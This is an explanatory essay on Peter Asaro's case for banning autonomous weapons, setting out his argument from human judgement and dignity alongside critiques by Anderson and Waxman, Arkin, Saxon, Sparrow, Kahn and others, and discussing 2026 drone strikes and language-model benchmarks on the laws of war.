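# Criticisms of Peter Asaro's case for banning autonomous weapons

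## What did Peter Asaro argue, and what would his ban forbid?

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon, or a network of sensors, computers and weapons, that can choose a target and attack it without a person deciding on that attack. For decades, navies have had guns that can do this to incoming missiles, but the dispute is mostly about autonomous weapons that target people.

Peter Asaro is a philosopher of technology at The New School in New York with a background in artificial intelligence and robot vision. He is one of the longest-standing advocates of a treaty against autonomous weapons. In September 2009 he founded the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC) with Jürgen Altmann, Noel Sharkey and Robert Sparrow. Their mission statement called for talks on a ban, on the grounds that "machines should not be allowed to make the decision to kill people." Asaro later became a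 spokesperson for the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of non-governmental organisations founded in 2012.

The full argument behind that line came from Asaro (2012), in *On banning autonomous weapon systems*, an article in the *International Review of the Red Cross*. Most critics of autonomous weapons at the time were making a point about competence: the machines of the day could not tell a soldier from a shepherd. Asaro agreed, but he saw that this objection expires on the day some clever programmer solves the problem. He wanted one that would not expire. Reduced to its skeleton, it runs:

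1. The laws of war presuppose a human being who interprets them and judges.
2. The rights to life and to due process forbid arbitrary killing.
3. Only human judgement, with human control and responsibility behind it, can keep a killing from being arbitrary.
4. So nobody may hand a machine the authority to start lethal force, however well the machine performs.

### From the laws of war to a ban

International humanitarian law, which includes the Geneva Conventions, governs how wars may be fought. Its two most relevant duties here are distinction and proportionality. Distinction requires an attacker to aim only at fighters and military objects, never at civilians. Proportionality forbids an attack when the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the expected military gain. Even Asaro's opponents Anderson and Waxman (2012) concede in *Law and Ethics for Robot Soldiers* that this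 comparison is one of apples and oranges, with no accepted formula for particular cases.

Asaro argues that distinction requires interpretation and is not just a sorting task. His example is the civilian who joins in the fighting and so loses protection. Guidance from the International Committee of the Red Cross sets three tests for this. The act must be likely to do harm above a certain threshold, cause that harm directly, and be designed to support one side of the conflict against the other. Someone who shoots at soldiers in self-defence against unlawful violence fails the last test and stays protected, although a camera would show only a person shooting at soldiers. Applying the tests means judging intentions, causes and local circumstances. Asaro contrasts this with chess, where the rules settle which moves are legal and nobody has to interpret them.

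Human rights law protects life at all times and allows exceptions only under narrow conditions. Asaro reads due process as the right to question a rule, and its application to one's own case, before someone who can understand the question. He concludes that human judgement is part of justice itself. On this view, a court staffed by software would differ in kind from a human court, and no level of performance could make it an acceptable substitute. He then applies this idea to the battlefield through the chain of command. A general may delegate authority to a colonel because the colonel can answer for its use, and the general must still supervise. A machine cannot answer for anything, so authority cannot be delegated to it.

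Asaro's argument depends almost entirely on the premise about arbitrariness, which he supports in two ways. First, he claims that no known computer system could weigh incompatible and even contradictory legal perspectives and draw insight from them. That was a safe claim in 2012, but it is much riskier now that language models argue both sides of a legal question on request. Second, he argues that judgement is part of what justice is. This doesn't depend on what computers can do, but it relies on the example of the courtroom, and war is not much like one. A soldier shot by a human sniper gets no hearing or appeal either. At most, the sniper considered for a moment whether to kill him. The dispute over dignity is mainly about whether a person is wronged by being killed without that moment of consideration.

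Asaro's argument also has a gap at the start, because the drafters of the Geneva Conventions certainly pictured human soldiers, but they had no alternative to picture, and it doesn't follow that they meant to require them. Asaro needs to show that they did because he is answering Anderson and Waxman, who said that the objection to killing by machine rests on "a moral principle that one either accepts or does not." He replies that the law already contains the principle, in its appeals to judgement and compassion and in the whole structure of due process. This gives the principle more support than intuition alone. It makes a decent case for writing the rule into a treaty, but a weaker one for the claim that the rule is already law.

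### Where the line falls

Asaro defines an autonomous weapon system as any automated system that can start lethal force without the "specific, conscious, and deliberate decision" of a human operator, controller or supervisor. He deliberately uses the word "system" to include combinations in which no single part looks like a killer robot. For example, a computer on one continent that could receive images from a surveillance drone on another and launch a missile from a third would be part of such a system.

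Asaro uses the US Air Force's "kill chain", the six-step cycle for carrying out a strike, to show which kinds of automation matter. A crew finds something of interest, fixes its position, tracks it, targets it (selects it for attack), engages it (attacks), and assesses the result. His ban would place no limit on using software to find, fix, track and assess. A weapon is autonomous in his sense when the target step or the engage step runs independently of direct human control. The Predator and Reaper drones of 2012 could take off, land and circle a point on their own, but the ban would not have covered them because a person still chose the target and fired.

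Military writers distinguish a person *in the loop*, who must approve each attack, from a person *on the loop*, who watches the system work and can stop it. Asaro is wary of having a person only on the loop, though he leaves "supervisory systems" among the borderline cases that treaty negotiators would have to settle. He doesn't think that having a person in the loop is enough either. He imagines a poorly trained operator pressing a button for each target in a list streaming down a screen, and remarks that such a person may be no better than an automaton. In his view, the person deciding to use force needs time, training and information, and must be answerable for the result. Supporters of a ban call this standard meaningful human control.

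The ban is therefore unusual for arms control. Earlier treaties banned an object, such as a landmine, or a kind of effect, while Asaro's would ban a way of making a decision. It would still allow much military software. If a program can tell fighters from civilians better than soldiers can, he wants armies to use it to advise soldiers. In the Carnegie Council interview *Killer Robots, Ethics, & Governance, with Peter Asaro* (2020), he does not object to a gun that refuses to fire when its user points it at a civilian. He also exempts missile defences, since they shoot at missiles and not at people. But he wants the ban to cover police forces and border guards, who fall outside the laws of war. He cites tear gas as a warning, because states banned it in international armed conflict but their police kept using it on crowds.

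Asaro also makes arguments that a reader could accept while rejecting everything above about judgement and justice. One concerns a gap in responsibility. War crimes generally require intent, and in Future of Life Institute's *Autonomous Weapons* (2016) Asaro points out that if nobody intended what a system did, a court may have nobody to convict. He worries that commanders could find this convenient. Victims would have little recourse against the manufacturer either, because, as he told Davey (2016), in *Who is Responsible for Autonomous Weapons?*, "You don't really have liability in war." He also expects leaders to start wars more readily when their own soldiers stay at home, and rival states to race one another for the technology. He fears, too, that two automated border systems could accidentally start a battle that no government ordered. In 2012 he compared this to the stock market's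 "flash crash" of May 2010, when trading programs reacting to one another drove the Dow Jones average down 1,000 points. These are predictions about consequences, so evidence could overturn them, unlike the argument from judgement.

### "Inevitable but incremental"

Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman, two American law professors, published the first sustained criticism of the ban in 2012. Their main objection was the practical one that autonomous weapons are coming and will arrive in small steps. Among their other complaints was that a ban might rule out weapons that spare civilians.

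Anderson and Waxman give the example of a small armed robot that protects peacekeepers from snipers. In its first version, the robot spots a weapon and alerts a soldier, who decides whether to shoot. In the next, the robot shoots unless the soldier vetoes it. When the enemy learns to jam the radio link, the engineers make the robot able to operate without it. Each change solved a problem of speed or jamming, and the human role shrank as a by-product, without anyone deciding to build a killer robot. Anderson and Waxman infer that states will never agree on which version to prohibit. They contrast this with the chemical weapons treaty, where everyone knew what was forbidden and the negotiators only had to control the ingredients. They also expect states that feel threatened to want autonomous weapons anyway.

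They still thought the United States should develop its own standards for such weapons early and openly, and persuade others to adopt them. So both sides wanted to act before practices became established, but they disagreed about whether to prohibit the weapons.

Asaro replied the same year. On inevitability, he distinguishes inventing a technology from adopting it. The light bulb looks inevitable in hindsight, but many attempts to sell it failed before one succeeded, and that success depended on electrical utilities that somebody had to build. Armies would have to pay for autonomous weapons, test them and decide to use them, and states can refuse at any of these steps. Calling the outcome certain closes off discussion of what states ought to accept. He also offered a fallback argument that matters more today than it did then. Even if armies were already using such weapons, their use "could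 still be banned going forward", because a treaty can outlaw a weapon after its introduction, as happened with landmines and cluster munitions.

Asaro took the small steps as a reason to set a limit in advance, as is usual when a series of harmless-looking changes leads to something unacceptable. His limit is that a human being must be meaningfully involved in deciding whether to use lethal force in each case.

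Anderson and Waxman held to their position in a later essay, *Law and Ethics for Autonomous Weapon Systems*. They called increasing automation "frankly inevitable" because it is happening across technology in general, from self-driving cars to high-frequency trading. Anderson (2017) then asked why anyone felt such urgency about weapons that were "thus far merely hypothetical". The two positions are compatible, but together they leave little time for a treaty, since it would be too early while the weapons are hypothetical and too late once they exist.

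### What has happened since

In February 2020 Asaro told the Carnegie Council that no autonomous weapon had really been "fielded" apart from missile defences, and that deployment was a few years away. This was a good forecast. In June 2026, in New Scientist's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026), a senior figure in the Ukrainian defence industry described a test from two years earlier. According to Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026), ten quadcopters flew towards the front near Bakhmut with instructions to destroy everything they encountered, and killed two Russian soldiers. The account relies on the manufacturer's word, and the test was a one-off.

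The evidence is better for a Russian drone strike that killed three people near a gas station in Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026, because specialists examined the wreckage, as reported in The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026). Castellanos-Jankiewicz, who wants a treaty, writes in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (2026) that the operators "selected a target category, not a victim" when they programmed the drone to destroy propane tanks there, and that it flew with no link to its operators.

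Anderson and Waxman's prediction about the technology has held up well, down to the mechanism. Michael Horowitz, a political scientist who oversaw the Pentagon office that rewrote its policy on these weapons, told Schneider in *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth* that Russian jamming had pushed Ukrainian engineers towards "last-mile autonomy". A drone with this capability, which is very nearly the peacekeepers' robot, carries on and strikes by itself if the link drops in the final kilometre.

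It does not follow that a ban is unworkable, and here Asaro's distinction between invention and adoption holds up. *Defining Autonomy*, a paper by the Washington think tank CSIS, puts the Pentagon's request for its autonomous warfare group at roughly $54 billion for the 2027 fiscal year. That spending is a choice, and legislators can refuse it. But the easiest time to act has passed. In 2012 Asaro could say that a ban would steer research before anyone depended on the weapons. A treaty now would have to persuade armies to give up something they are trying out in a war, where jamming makes the link to a human operator a liability. The landmine and cluster-munition treaties show that states can outlaw weapons already in use, though Asaro says only that those treaties made the weapons harder to sell and costlier to use, not that they eliminated them.

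The objection about small steps has held up better. Asaro's treaty would clearly forbid the Bakhmut test, because people chose an area and machines chose whom to kill. Last-mile autonomy is harder to classify. If a pilot picks out a particular tank before the link drops, a person has made the decision and the drone only carries it out. But if the drone searches for a match in a library of permitted targets after the link drops, the machine chooses the target. The aircraft could be identical in both cases. The Zaporizhzhia strike lies somewhere between, since people chose the place and the kind of object, but nobody chose to kill the three people who died.

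Some of the disagreement about definitions is shallower than it looks. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, complains that no one can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means, and CSIS says both that nobody has fielded "true end-to-end edge autonomy" and that Russia is "already fielding fully autonomous systems". But the first phrase describes a machine that plans its own route, navigates without satellites, finds its target and chooses how to strike. Asaro's threshold is far lower, and a crude drone that can only recognise a fuel tank and dive at it meets that threshold if no person chose that tank. The Pentagon's own wording, a system that can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator", is close to his. Anderson and Waxman predicted that states would be unable to agree on what to prohibit. The evidence so far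 suggests that they could agree on a wording, and that the harder task is deciding how specific a human decision must be to count as choosing the target.

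## If machines could tell civilians from fighters better than soldiers can, would a ban cost lives?

In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, the roboticist Ronald Arkin argues that robots could treat civilians more humanely than soldiers do. If he is right, a ban would lead to more civilian deaths. He expects robots to behave better than people in war, though not perfectly, and he thinks the human standard is low. His main evidence is a 2006 report from the US Surgeon General's office on American troops in Iraq. About 10% of the troops said they had hit or kicked civilians, or damaged civilian property, without need, and 17% agreed with treating every noncombatant as an insurgent. Among marines, 60% did not agree that they would report a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent person.

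A soldier who can't tell whether the man in the doorway is armed may shoot first, because waiting could be fatal, while a robot can wait because only a machine would be lost. A robot also doesn't act out of fear or revenge. Arkin adds that people under stress distort new information to fit what they already expect, which he thinks contributed to the USS *Vincennes* shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988.

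His laboratory turned this into a design called the "ethical governor", software that sits between the program proposing an attack and the weapon. The governor converts sensor data into simple statements, such as that the target is near a hospital. It blocks the attack if the laws of war or the mission's orders prohibit it, or if no order requires it. Otherwise, it searches the available weapons and release points for the combination that would do the least harm to civilians, and blocks the attack if even that harm would be too great for the value of the target. In one simulation, enemy soldiers gathered for a funeral, and the governor stopped a drone from bombing them because the cemetery counted as a cultural landmark. In another, the drone found a convoy between a hospital, an apartment block and a taxi. The governor chose a release point that spared both buildings, though the attack might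 have killed the people in the taxi.

But the governor relies on another part of the robot to identify the target as an enemy. Arkin assumed that engineers would eventually find a way to do this. He lists telling fighters from civilians among the "daunting problems remaining".

Anderson and Waxman apply the argument to a treaty. They argue that a ban would give up any weapon that would have harmed fewer civilians than a soldier, and that nobody would see the loss because the weapon would never be built. In The New Republic's *Armed Robots* they call it "morally wrong not to seek such gains as can be had", while granting that no one knows how large the gains would be. They value soldiers' virtues as a means of protecting civilians, so they would prefer a machine without virtues if it protected civilians more reliably.

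The American government made a similar case to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), the United Nations treaty under which states discuss autonomous weapons. Its paper *Humanitarian benefits of emerging technologies* (2018) lists five ways to spare civilians: munitions that disarm themselves, software that spots civilians in surveillance video, better forecasts of blast damage, automated targeting, and robots that face enemy fire so that soldiers don't have to shoot back immediately. Its best-known example is the Thanh Hoa bridge in Vietnam, which survived hundreds of American sorties over seven years until a few laser-guided bombs destroyed it.

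The bridge is a weak example here because a person had chosen it as the target. Most of the other examples would be legal under Asaro's ban. One exception is the CBU-105, a bomb that releases smaller munitions that find tanks by themselves. The American paper makes a good case that automation helps to hit a chosen object, and Asaro accepts this. The objection to his ban depends on a machine being better than soldiers at judging whom an army may attack.

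### The man on the roof

Asaro first replies that this judgement is not a sorting task, and he cites the Red Cross test for civilians who take a direct part in hostilities. If a man in ordinary clothes stands on a roof, watches an army convoy pass and talks into a phone, the army may attack him only if his call meets all three parts of the test.

To meet the threshold of harm, the call must be likely to damage the army's operations, or to cause death, injury or destruction among people and things that the law protects. It does if he is giving the convoy's position to fighters with a roadside bomb, but not if he is telling his sister to keep her children indoors. Direct causation requires the harm to follow in one causal step. A phone call does no damage by itself, but it still counts if it is an integral part of a specific attack, for example because the bomber is waiting for the caller's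 signal. If he is only gossiping with a cousin who may later talk to the fighters, there are too many steps. The call fails the third part, belligerent nexus, if he is working for thieves who want the convoy's fuel, because he is not helping either side of the war.

All these versions would look the same from above, which is a strong argument against weapons that recognise a shape and attack it, such as the quadcopters at Bakhmut, but a much weaker argument that no machine could ever apply the test. A soldier who sees only a man with a phone can't apply it either, and a language model with a transcript of the call could at least try. The accuracy of a judgement can also be measured. Doctors use judgement when they read scans, and hospitals still count their mistakes. According to the guidance Asaro himself quotes, the three requirements together "permit a reliable distinction". If they do,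 some people or machines will draw that distinction more reliably than others.

Anderson and Waxman also suggest avoiding the problem by programming a weapon not to fire when it detects a person within a set distance of the target, or by using it only where there are hardly any civilians, such as under the sea. A weapon with the first rule would spare the man on the roof just by detecting that a person was there, but it would be of little use in a town, where civilians are in most danger.

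### How good are the machines now?

In 2012 Asaro also doubted that the technology would arrive soon. He called such problems "computationally intractable" in general, and thought that even artificially intelligent weapons would need programming in advance and could learn very little. These doubts are out of date. Modern systems learn most of what they do from data, and the best of them handle legal questions about war fairly well.

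In *WARBENCH*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave nine language models 136 written scenarios drawn from real conflicts since 1945, with dilemmas such as human shields and military targets next to protected buildings. Three experts in military law wrote checklists, and three language models used them to grade the answers. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro, which ran in data centres, kept within the law in 92.0% and 88.5%, respectively, of the decisions where a legal constraint applied. Three small models that ran on a gaming laptop scored only 31% to 38.5%, and sometimes approved strikes on hospitals without mentioning that hospitals have legal protection. When Li and colleagues compressed the small models to save memory and time, the scores fell as low as 7.5%.

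A score of 92% is hard to reconcile with the claim that machines can't do this kind of reasoning at all. But the models received the scenarios as text, so someone had already described the battlefield for them. The three graders were also among the nine models tested, which is a reason for some caution about the exact figures.

Finding objects in images is a separate skill, and the results are worse. Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition*, tested eight families of off-the-shelf image detectors on 3,316 frames of military video from France and Norway. They measured average precision, which rises when a detector finds more of the objects or raises fewer false alarms. The best detector scored 29.3% when a detection's outline had to overlap the true one by at least half. Most people appear as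 small objects in drone footage, and no detector reached 10% for small objects seen from the air on a stricter version of the measure.

These percentages are not hit rates, and some of the low scores came from trivial errors, such as an outline that left out a tank's barrel. The detectors also had no training on military images, which Liezenga and colleagues conclude is still essential. More importantly for Asaro's argument, they put civilian cars and battle tanks in a single "vehicle" class. So they measured whether software can find a vehicle, and left a human operator to decide whether it may be attacked.

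It is also unclear what score would be good enough. The benchmark in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) counts how often a language model picks a purely civilian target, and any rate above zero is a sign of unlawful conduct. Arkin would accept a rate above zero if soldiers did worse. Testing his claim would require showing soldiers and machines the same scenes and counting the mistakes of both.

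### Skill without authority

Asaro's second reply doesn't depend on how good the machines are. He separates the empirical question of whether a computer can make these decisions well from the moral question of whether it ought to make them at all. The think tank CNAS made a related point to diplomats in Geneva in its *Statement at United Nations CCW Expert Meeting on Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2016), arguing that bans based on the current state of technology "make little sense".

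The distinction is sound, but it doesn't answer the objection, because someone can agree that a machine has no right to decide and still ask how many people will die if armies follow that principle. Defenders of the dignity argument think the principle is worth upholding even if many people die as a result. Asaro's third reply is that upholding it need not lead to more deaths, because an army can use the machine's skill without giving it authority. He accepts both the advisory software and the gun that won't fire at civilians, which do this. Such a gun is roughly Arkin's ethical governor with a human shooter in place of the robot.

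Asaro adds that remote control already gives armies much of what Arkin hopes for. The operator of an unmanned vehicle has no need to shoot first either, because nobody is inside it. This answers Arkin's point about self-preservation well, but his point about anger less well. Arkin also worries that crews who kill from the other side of the world become numb to killing.

Asaro also argues against Arkin that human feelings prevent some killings. He told the Carnegie Council that soldiers in Tahrir Square during the Arab Spring refused an order to attack the public, and that robots would not have refused. A robot with Arkin's ethical governor might refuse, but his design lets two key-holders change the laws of war stored in the robot, and a government that wanted to fire on a crowd would presumably control both keys.

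Some invented numbers show the advantage of requiring both a machine and a person to approve each strike. Suppose that the machine acting alone would carry out 1,000 strikes, 20 of them wrongful. If the person stops 12 of the wrongful strikes, 8 remain. If the person is tired and approves everything, all 20 remain, which is no worse than the machine alone. The total can't rise above 20, because the person can only remove strikes from the list. But if the person also rejects 98 of the 980 lawful strikes by mistake, leaving 882, the army misses those targets. Requiring a person's approval also causes delay and makes the army dependent on a radio link.

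The limit of 20 holds only if nothing else changes. Engineers may let the machine propose more doubtful targets because they expect a person to catch the mistakes. If approval takes five minutes, a family may walk into the area after the machine has checked it.

Sometimes people also die because a target was missed. If a gunman opened fire on a crowded market and jammed the radio link to the robot guarding it, Asaro's rule would require the robot to do nothing, and people would die whom it might have saved. His exemption for missile defence covers the fastest cases, such as incoming rockets, but not this one. A commander who is barred from using a drone without a radio link may also turn to artillery, which could kill more civilians than the drone would have. A machine that only gives advice would not help in these situations, and Anderson and Waxman are right that a ban could lead to deaths.

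A robot with no link must also do all its computing on board. In the tests by Li and colleagues, the models that broke the law most of the time were the ones small enough to run on a laptop. A simpler robot could shoot at anyone who fires a gun, but then it might kill a shopkeeper defending the crowd. Anderson and Waxman themselves expect somebody to sell a weapon that attacks whoever is shooting and takes no account of civilians nearby, and they say the United States would consider it illegal. So the humanitarian case for autonomy is strongest when the link fails, but that is also when there is the least evidence that the machine would judge well. Better small models could change that quickly.

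### Longer target lists

Asaro's last reply is that a more accurate weapon can kill more civilians in total, because armies use it more. In 2020 he said that when the US military moved from "dumb" bombs to "smart" ones, the cost of attacking a target fell about tenfold and target lists grew tenfold. He gave both figures in passing, without a source, so they are best taken as his own estimates. The Thanh Hoa bridge fits his claim about cost, but one bridge can't establish an average, and it isn't evidence about the length of target lists.

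Machines that make fewer mistakes per strike could still carry out more wrongful strikes if they strike more often. Suppose, with invented numbers, that soldiers carry out 100 strikes and 6% are wrongful, while machines carry out 1,000 and 2% are wrongful. Wrongful strikes rise from 6 to 20, although each strike is a third as likely to be a mistake. The totals would be equal if the machines carried out 300 strikes. Asaro is also concerned about bystanders, who can be killed even when a strike hits the right target.

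The machines in this example also hit 980 lawful targets instead of 94. Those extra strikes could save more civilians than the extra mistakes killed if they ended the war a year earlier, but not if the army was only bombing increasingly unimportant targets. The legal rule of proportionality doesn't resolve this question, because it applies to each attack separately and doesn't require anyone to consider the total.

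Anderson and Waxman object to a similar argument, that safer weapons will tempt leaders into more wars. They write that giving up protection for civilians for that reason amounts to "holding those endangered humans as hostages". The charge doesn't fit Asaro's argument about target lists, because there he is asking whether more civilians will die, not using them to put pressure on anyone.

People chose the targets for smart bombs, so if the target lists grew, they grew under human control, and a ban on autonomous weapons would have made no difference. The advisory software that Asaro approves of could make the lists grow again. His argument is therefore mainly against making precise strikes easier. Autonomy does remove a remaining limit, the number of people available to approve strikes. If a trained person needs ten minutes for each decision, approving 1,000 strikes takes about 167 hours,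 and an army short of such people will carry out fewer. If the person presses a button every ten seconds, approving them takes less than three hours, and the ban does almost nothing to shorten the list.

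## Does being killed by a machine's decision violate human dignity?

Suppose an autonomous weapon kills an enemy soldier instantly and hurts nobody else, and a military lawyer reviews the attack and finds it lawful. According to the dignity argument, the army has still wronged the soldier, because no human decided that he should die.

Asaro's 2012 article barely uses the word "dignity". It appears in the conclusion beside morality, justice and law, where he writes that each killing deserves "human attention and consideration" because taking a life is so serious. He developed the idea further in a talk in Florence in April 2014, which Saxon (2016) describes in *Autonomous Weapon Systems, Human Dignity and International Law*, a doctoral thesis at Leiden. Asaro argued that letting a machine take a life demeans the value of life. He said that people deserve respect before anyone deprives them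 of their rights, and that the people an army kills deserve a valid reason because death is irrevocable. In his view, software can't give them that respect because its calculation is not a human review. He added that algorithms are "locked in" and "preclude moral growth", whereas a person can come to see that a rule is wrong.

Asaro's demand for a valid reason to kill is ambiguous. It could mean that the army must give the targeted soldier an explanation, which is impossible in battle. It could mean only that a good reason must exist, but one may exist for an autonomous drone's attack too, since the target is an enemy soldier. To object to such attacks, Asaro needs the stronger claim that a person must weigh the reason before the killing.

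### What the law owes an enemy

Saxon's first objection is that the law of war lets soldiers kill enemy soldiers without giving them a reason. The law's proportionality rule also permits some civilian deaths, though the civilians will probably never learn how the attacker weighed those deaths against the military advantage. The objection defeats any claim to an explanation, but it doesn't show that a machine may do the weighing.

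He also points out that the law sometimes lets necessity override dignity. An army retreating through its own country may destroy things its civilians need to survive, for instance by flooding low-lying land to stop an invader. The official commentary on this rule mentions no duty to explain the decision to the civilians. So dignity can give way in war, but not necessarily in every case. Military necessity never permits torturing a prisoner, and Asaro wants his rule to be equally strict.

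Saxon's most important objection is that losing one's life is not the same as losing one's dignity. Survivors of Treblinka told the journalist Vasily Grossman that living there was far more terrible than dying there. In 2001 the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held that murder is not in itself an outrage upon personal dignity. The European and Inter-American human rights courts likewise treat the right to life and the ban on degrading treatment separately. Saxon concludes that it matters how we are treated and why, "not who or what is treating us."

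Saxon's footnotes contain some evidence against his view. Germany's constitutional court calls human life the vital basis of human dignity, so a German government that violates a person's right to life also violates their dignity. The International Criminal Court counts dead people among the possible victims of outrages upon dignity, and its judges have applied this to burying corpses in latrine pits. A corpse can't feel humiliated, so a person's dignity can be violated without that person noticing. Saxon correctly answers that the International Criminal Court's rulings concern the treatment of bodies, not the act of killing.

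On moral growth, he agrees that soldiers sometimes show restraint that no rule requires. After beating back a Union attack at Fredericksburg in 1862, Confederate forces left the weakened enemy alone because, one officer recalled, they had no appetite for more bloodshed. But he argues that many people never grow morally, citing the mass executions by Islamic State. Asaro can reply that people at least have the capacity to grow. Asaro's phrase "locked in" holds up less well now, since engineers can retrain a weapon's software between missions.

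These rulings also test Asaro's reply to Anderson and Waxman that the law already contains his principle. He added that the law requires a human legal agent, whatever morality requires. None of the rulings Saxon collects condemns an otherwise lawful killing because of who or what carried it out. Shany and Shereshevsky (2025) note the closest support in *Programmed to Obey*, which comes from the UN Human Rights Committee. In its comment on the right to life, the committee wrote that autonomous weapons "lacking in human compassion and judgment" raise difficult legal and ethical questions. So Asaro is right that the principle is more than a private intuition, but a court would struggle to convict anyone on the basis of it.

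### Shells, missiles and robots

A gunner who shells a distant trench knows nothing about the men in it, and few people think this violates the men's dignity. Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official, wrote in his book *Army of None* that no legal, ethical or historical tradition gives enemies "the right to die a dignified death in war". Anthony Pfaff, a retired US Army colonel, quotes the line in *Respect for Persons and the Ethics of Autonomous Weapons*, published in The Strategy Bridge.

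Ariadna Pop, a Swiss diplomat with a doctorate in philosophy, made a similar point on the blog of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC). She argues that if dignity comes from our capacity to make our own choices, then every weapon that kills us violates it, including missiles and air strikes. She also considers the view that dignity is a high rank, so being killed by something of lower rank is an insult. But then a virus would violate the dignity of everyone it killed, which she finds implausible. One answer is that the insult comes from the person who chooses such a killer. A ruler who throws a prisoner to the lions insults him, whereas a man killed by a lion in the wild has only suffered a misfortune.

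Robert Sparrow, who co-founded ICRAC with Asaro, makes a similar argument. He concedes more to supporters of autonomous weapons than most critics do, including that machines might identify tanks or submarines more reliably than people can. *Robots and Respect* (Sparrow 2016) starts from the philosopher Thomas Nagel's view that enemies owe each other respect even while they fight. On this view, whatever one person does to another must be aimed at him "as a subject", not just at a situation. A soldier who attacks a man because he is a combatant acknowledges that the man would otherwise have a right to be left alone. If a robot chooses the target, nobody seems to stand in that relationship to him.

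But Sparrow acknowledges that a robot might also be a tool, in which case the relationship is between the victim and the officer who launched it. An officer who fires a cruise missile at distant coordinates probably doesn't know whom it will kill, and a mine kills whoever sets it off. If people can use those weapons and still respect the people they kill, Sparrow cannot see why the same couldn't be true of robots. He warns the robots' supporters, though, that the more they praise a machine for making complex decisions, the harder it becomes to call it a mere tool.

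Sparrow bases his case on social convention. Mutilating an enemy's corpse causes the dead man no suffering, but it is a war crime because it expresses contempt for him, and what expresses contempt depends partly on a society's conventions. Surveys show that many people are hostile to allowing robots to kill, which Sparrow takes as evidence that using them this way expresses contempt. He admits that relying on convention makes the case "much weaker than critics might prefer", but he thinks it is strong enough to justify a treaty.

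Ryan Jenkins and Duncan Purves replied to Sparrow under the same title, *Robots and Respect* (2016). They call the distinction between autonomous weapons and accepted ones "illusory". They also argue that if an army may send soldiers, and sending robots instead would kill fewer civilians, then sending the robots is compatible with respect. Their comparison works well against the claim that nobody decides, but Sparrow had already partly abandoned that claim. It works less well against his appeal to custom, because physically similar acts, such as burying a body at sea and dumping one overboard, can express different things.

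Relying on custom is a problem because customs change. People who find killer robots degrading today may get used to them, as they got used to bombers. And if custom determines what is degrading, campaigners who persuade the public that these weapons are degrading also help to make them so. Sparrow replies that campaigns against chemical weapons and cluster munitions went through the same stage, and that when a campaign succeeds, people see the ban as recognising a wrong that already existed. But the fact that people see it this way afterwards doesn't show that they are right.

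The military ethicist Deane-Peter Baker raises a more practical difficulty in *The Awkwardness of the Dignity Objection to Autonomous Weapons* (The Strategy Bridge). He expects armies to prefer optionally autonomous weapons, which can operate by themselves or take orders from a remote pilot. When such a drone kills someone, only the person who set the switch knows which mode it was in. Everyone else can say only that the army may have violated the victim's dignity. Baker grants that a hidden violation is still a violation, just as a peeping Tom whom nobody catches has still invaded someone's privacy.

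So his point doesn't refute Asaro. It is a bigger problem for Sparrow, because it is odd for an insult to depend on shared public meanings if the public can't tell when it has happened. Even so, a soldier who mutilates a corpse in secret has done wrong, although the public doesn't know about it.

### A machine that behaves like a good soldier

In *Lethal autonomous weapon systems and respect for human dignity*, Kahn (2022) answers Asaro by name and proposes a basic standard of respect for any attack in a just war. The attack must be militarily necessary, distinguish fighters from civilians, never target civilians, and keep incidental harm to them as low as possible. A machine meets this standard if it acts just as a responsible soldier would, whatever goes on inside it.

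Kahn imagines an officer who must capture a vital position. The only soldiers available would probably attack civilians, but the officer also has autonomous weapons that distinguish civilians from fighters very accurately. Kahn thinks respect for dignity permits the officer to use the machines, and requires it if capturing the position would also prevent large-scale assaults on the dignity of civilians. He says the same even if well-behaved soldiers are available, provided the machines are better still.

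He allows that killing people with a robot may insult them. A university does nothing wrong by sending a robot to kill the rats in a derelict building, but sending one to kill people might express the thought that they are vermin too. He then divides violations of dignity into two kinds. "Basic" violations, such as torture and slavery, damage a person's ability to live a self-directed life, and he includes failing to protect civilians when one could have. Contempt for enemy soldiers is "non-basic", and he argues that preventing a basic violation takes priority over avoiding a non-basic one.

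This is a strong reply to an absolute ban when civilian lives are at stake. It is weaker in the case of the lone soldier, because there is no civilian whose protection could outweigh the contempt. Kahn accepts that if autonomous weapons do express contempt, it will be wrong for armies to use them in many situations. His reason for ranking contempt so low is also doubtful. He says the attitude behind an attack doesn't diminish the soldiers who die in it, but neither does mutilating their corpses, which is still seriously wrong.

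Pfaff makes a related case for autonomous weapons, although he thinks Scharre misses the point about respect. He borrows the principle that following a policy that sometimes helps a person and never harms them counts as acting for that person's sake. If precise machines put nobody at greater risk, using them shows respect for the people they might spare. That may be true of civilians, but a more precise weapon usually puts enemy soldiers at greater risk.

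### The choice not to shoot

Yuval Shany and Yahli Shereshevsky, two Israeli international lawyers, want human control but think arguments like Asaro's leave a question unanswered. If engineers program a weapon to attack only lawful targets, how does a soldier's decision to shoot differ from the decisions of the people who programmed and launched the weapon?

Shany and Shereshevsky answer that the law of war permits soldiers to kill enemy soldiers but never obliges them to. They cite George Orwell, who held his fire in the Spanish Civil War when a half-dressed man ran along the top of a trench, holding up his trousers with both hands. Orwell had come to shoot fascists, but this man was "visibly a fellow-creature". Shooting him would have been lawful. Shany and Shereshevsky fear that autonomous weapons would use all the force the law allows against every lawful target, so that no one would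 be spared in this way. They count this as a loss of dignity for both the soldier, who can no longer choose to show mercy, and the enemy, who can no longer hope for it.

Shany and Shereshevsky identify a real difference between a person and a machine at the moment of attack, but they describe it too broadly. They value the possibility that a soldier might spare someone even out of "sheer whim". An engineer could program a drone to spare one target in a hundred at random. The outcome would then be uncertain until the last second, but hardly anyone would think the drone had treated the other ninety-nine with respect. Orwell's decision mattered because it was a response to the man he saw. This makes the argument depend on compassion again, which Shany and Shereshevsky had hoped to avoid because soldiers also act out of anger and cruelty.

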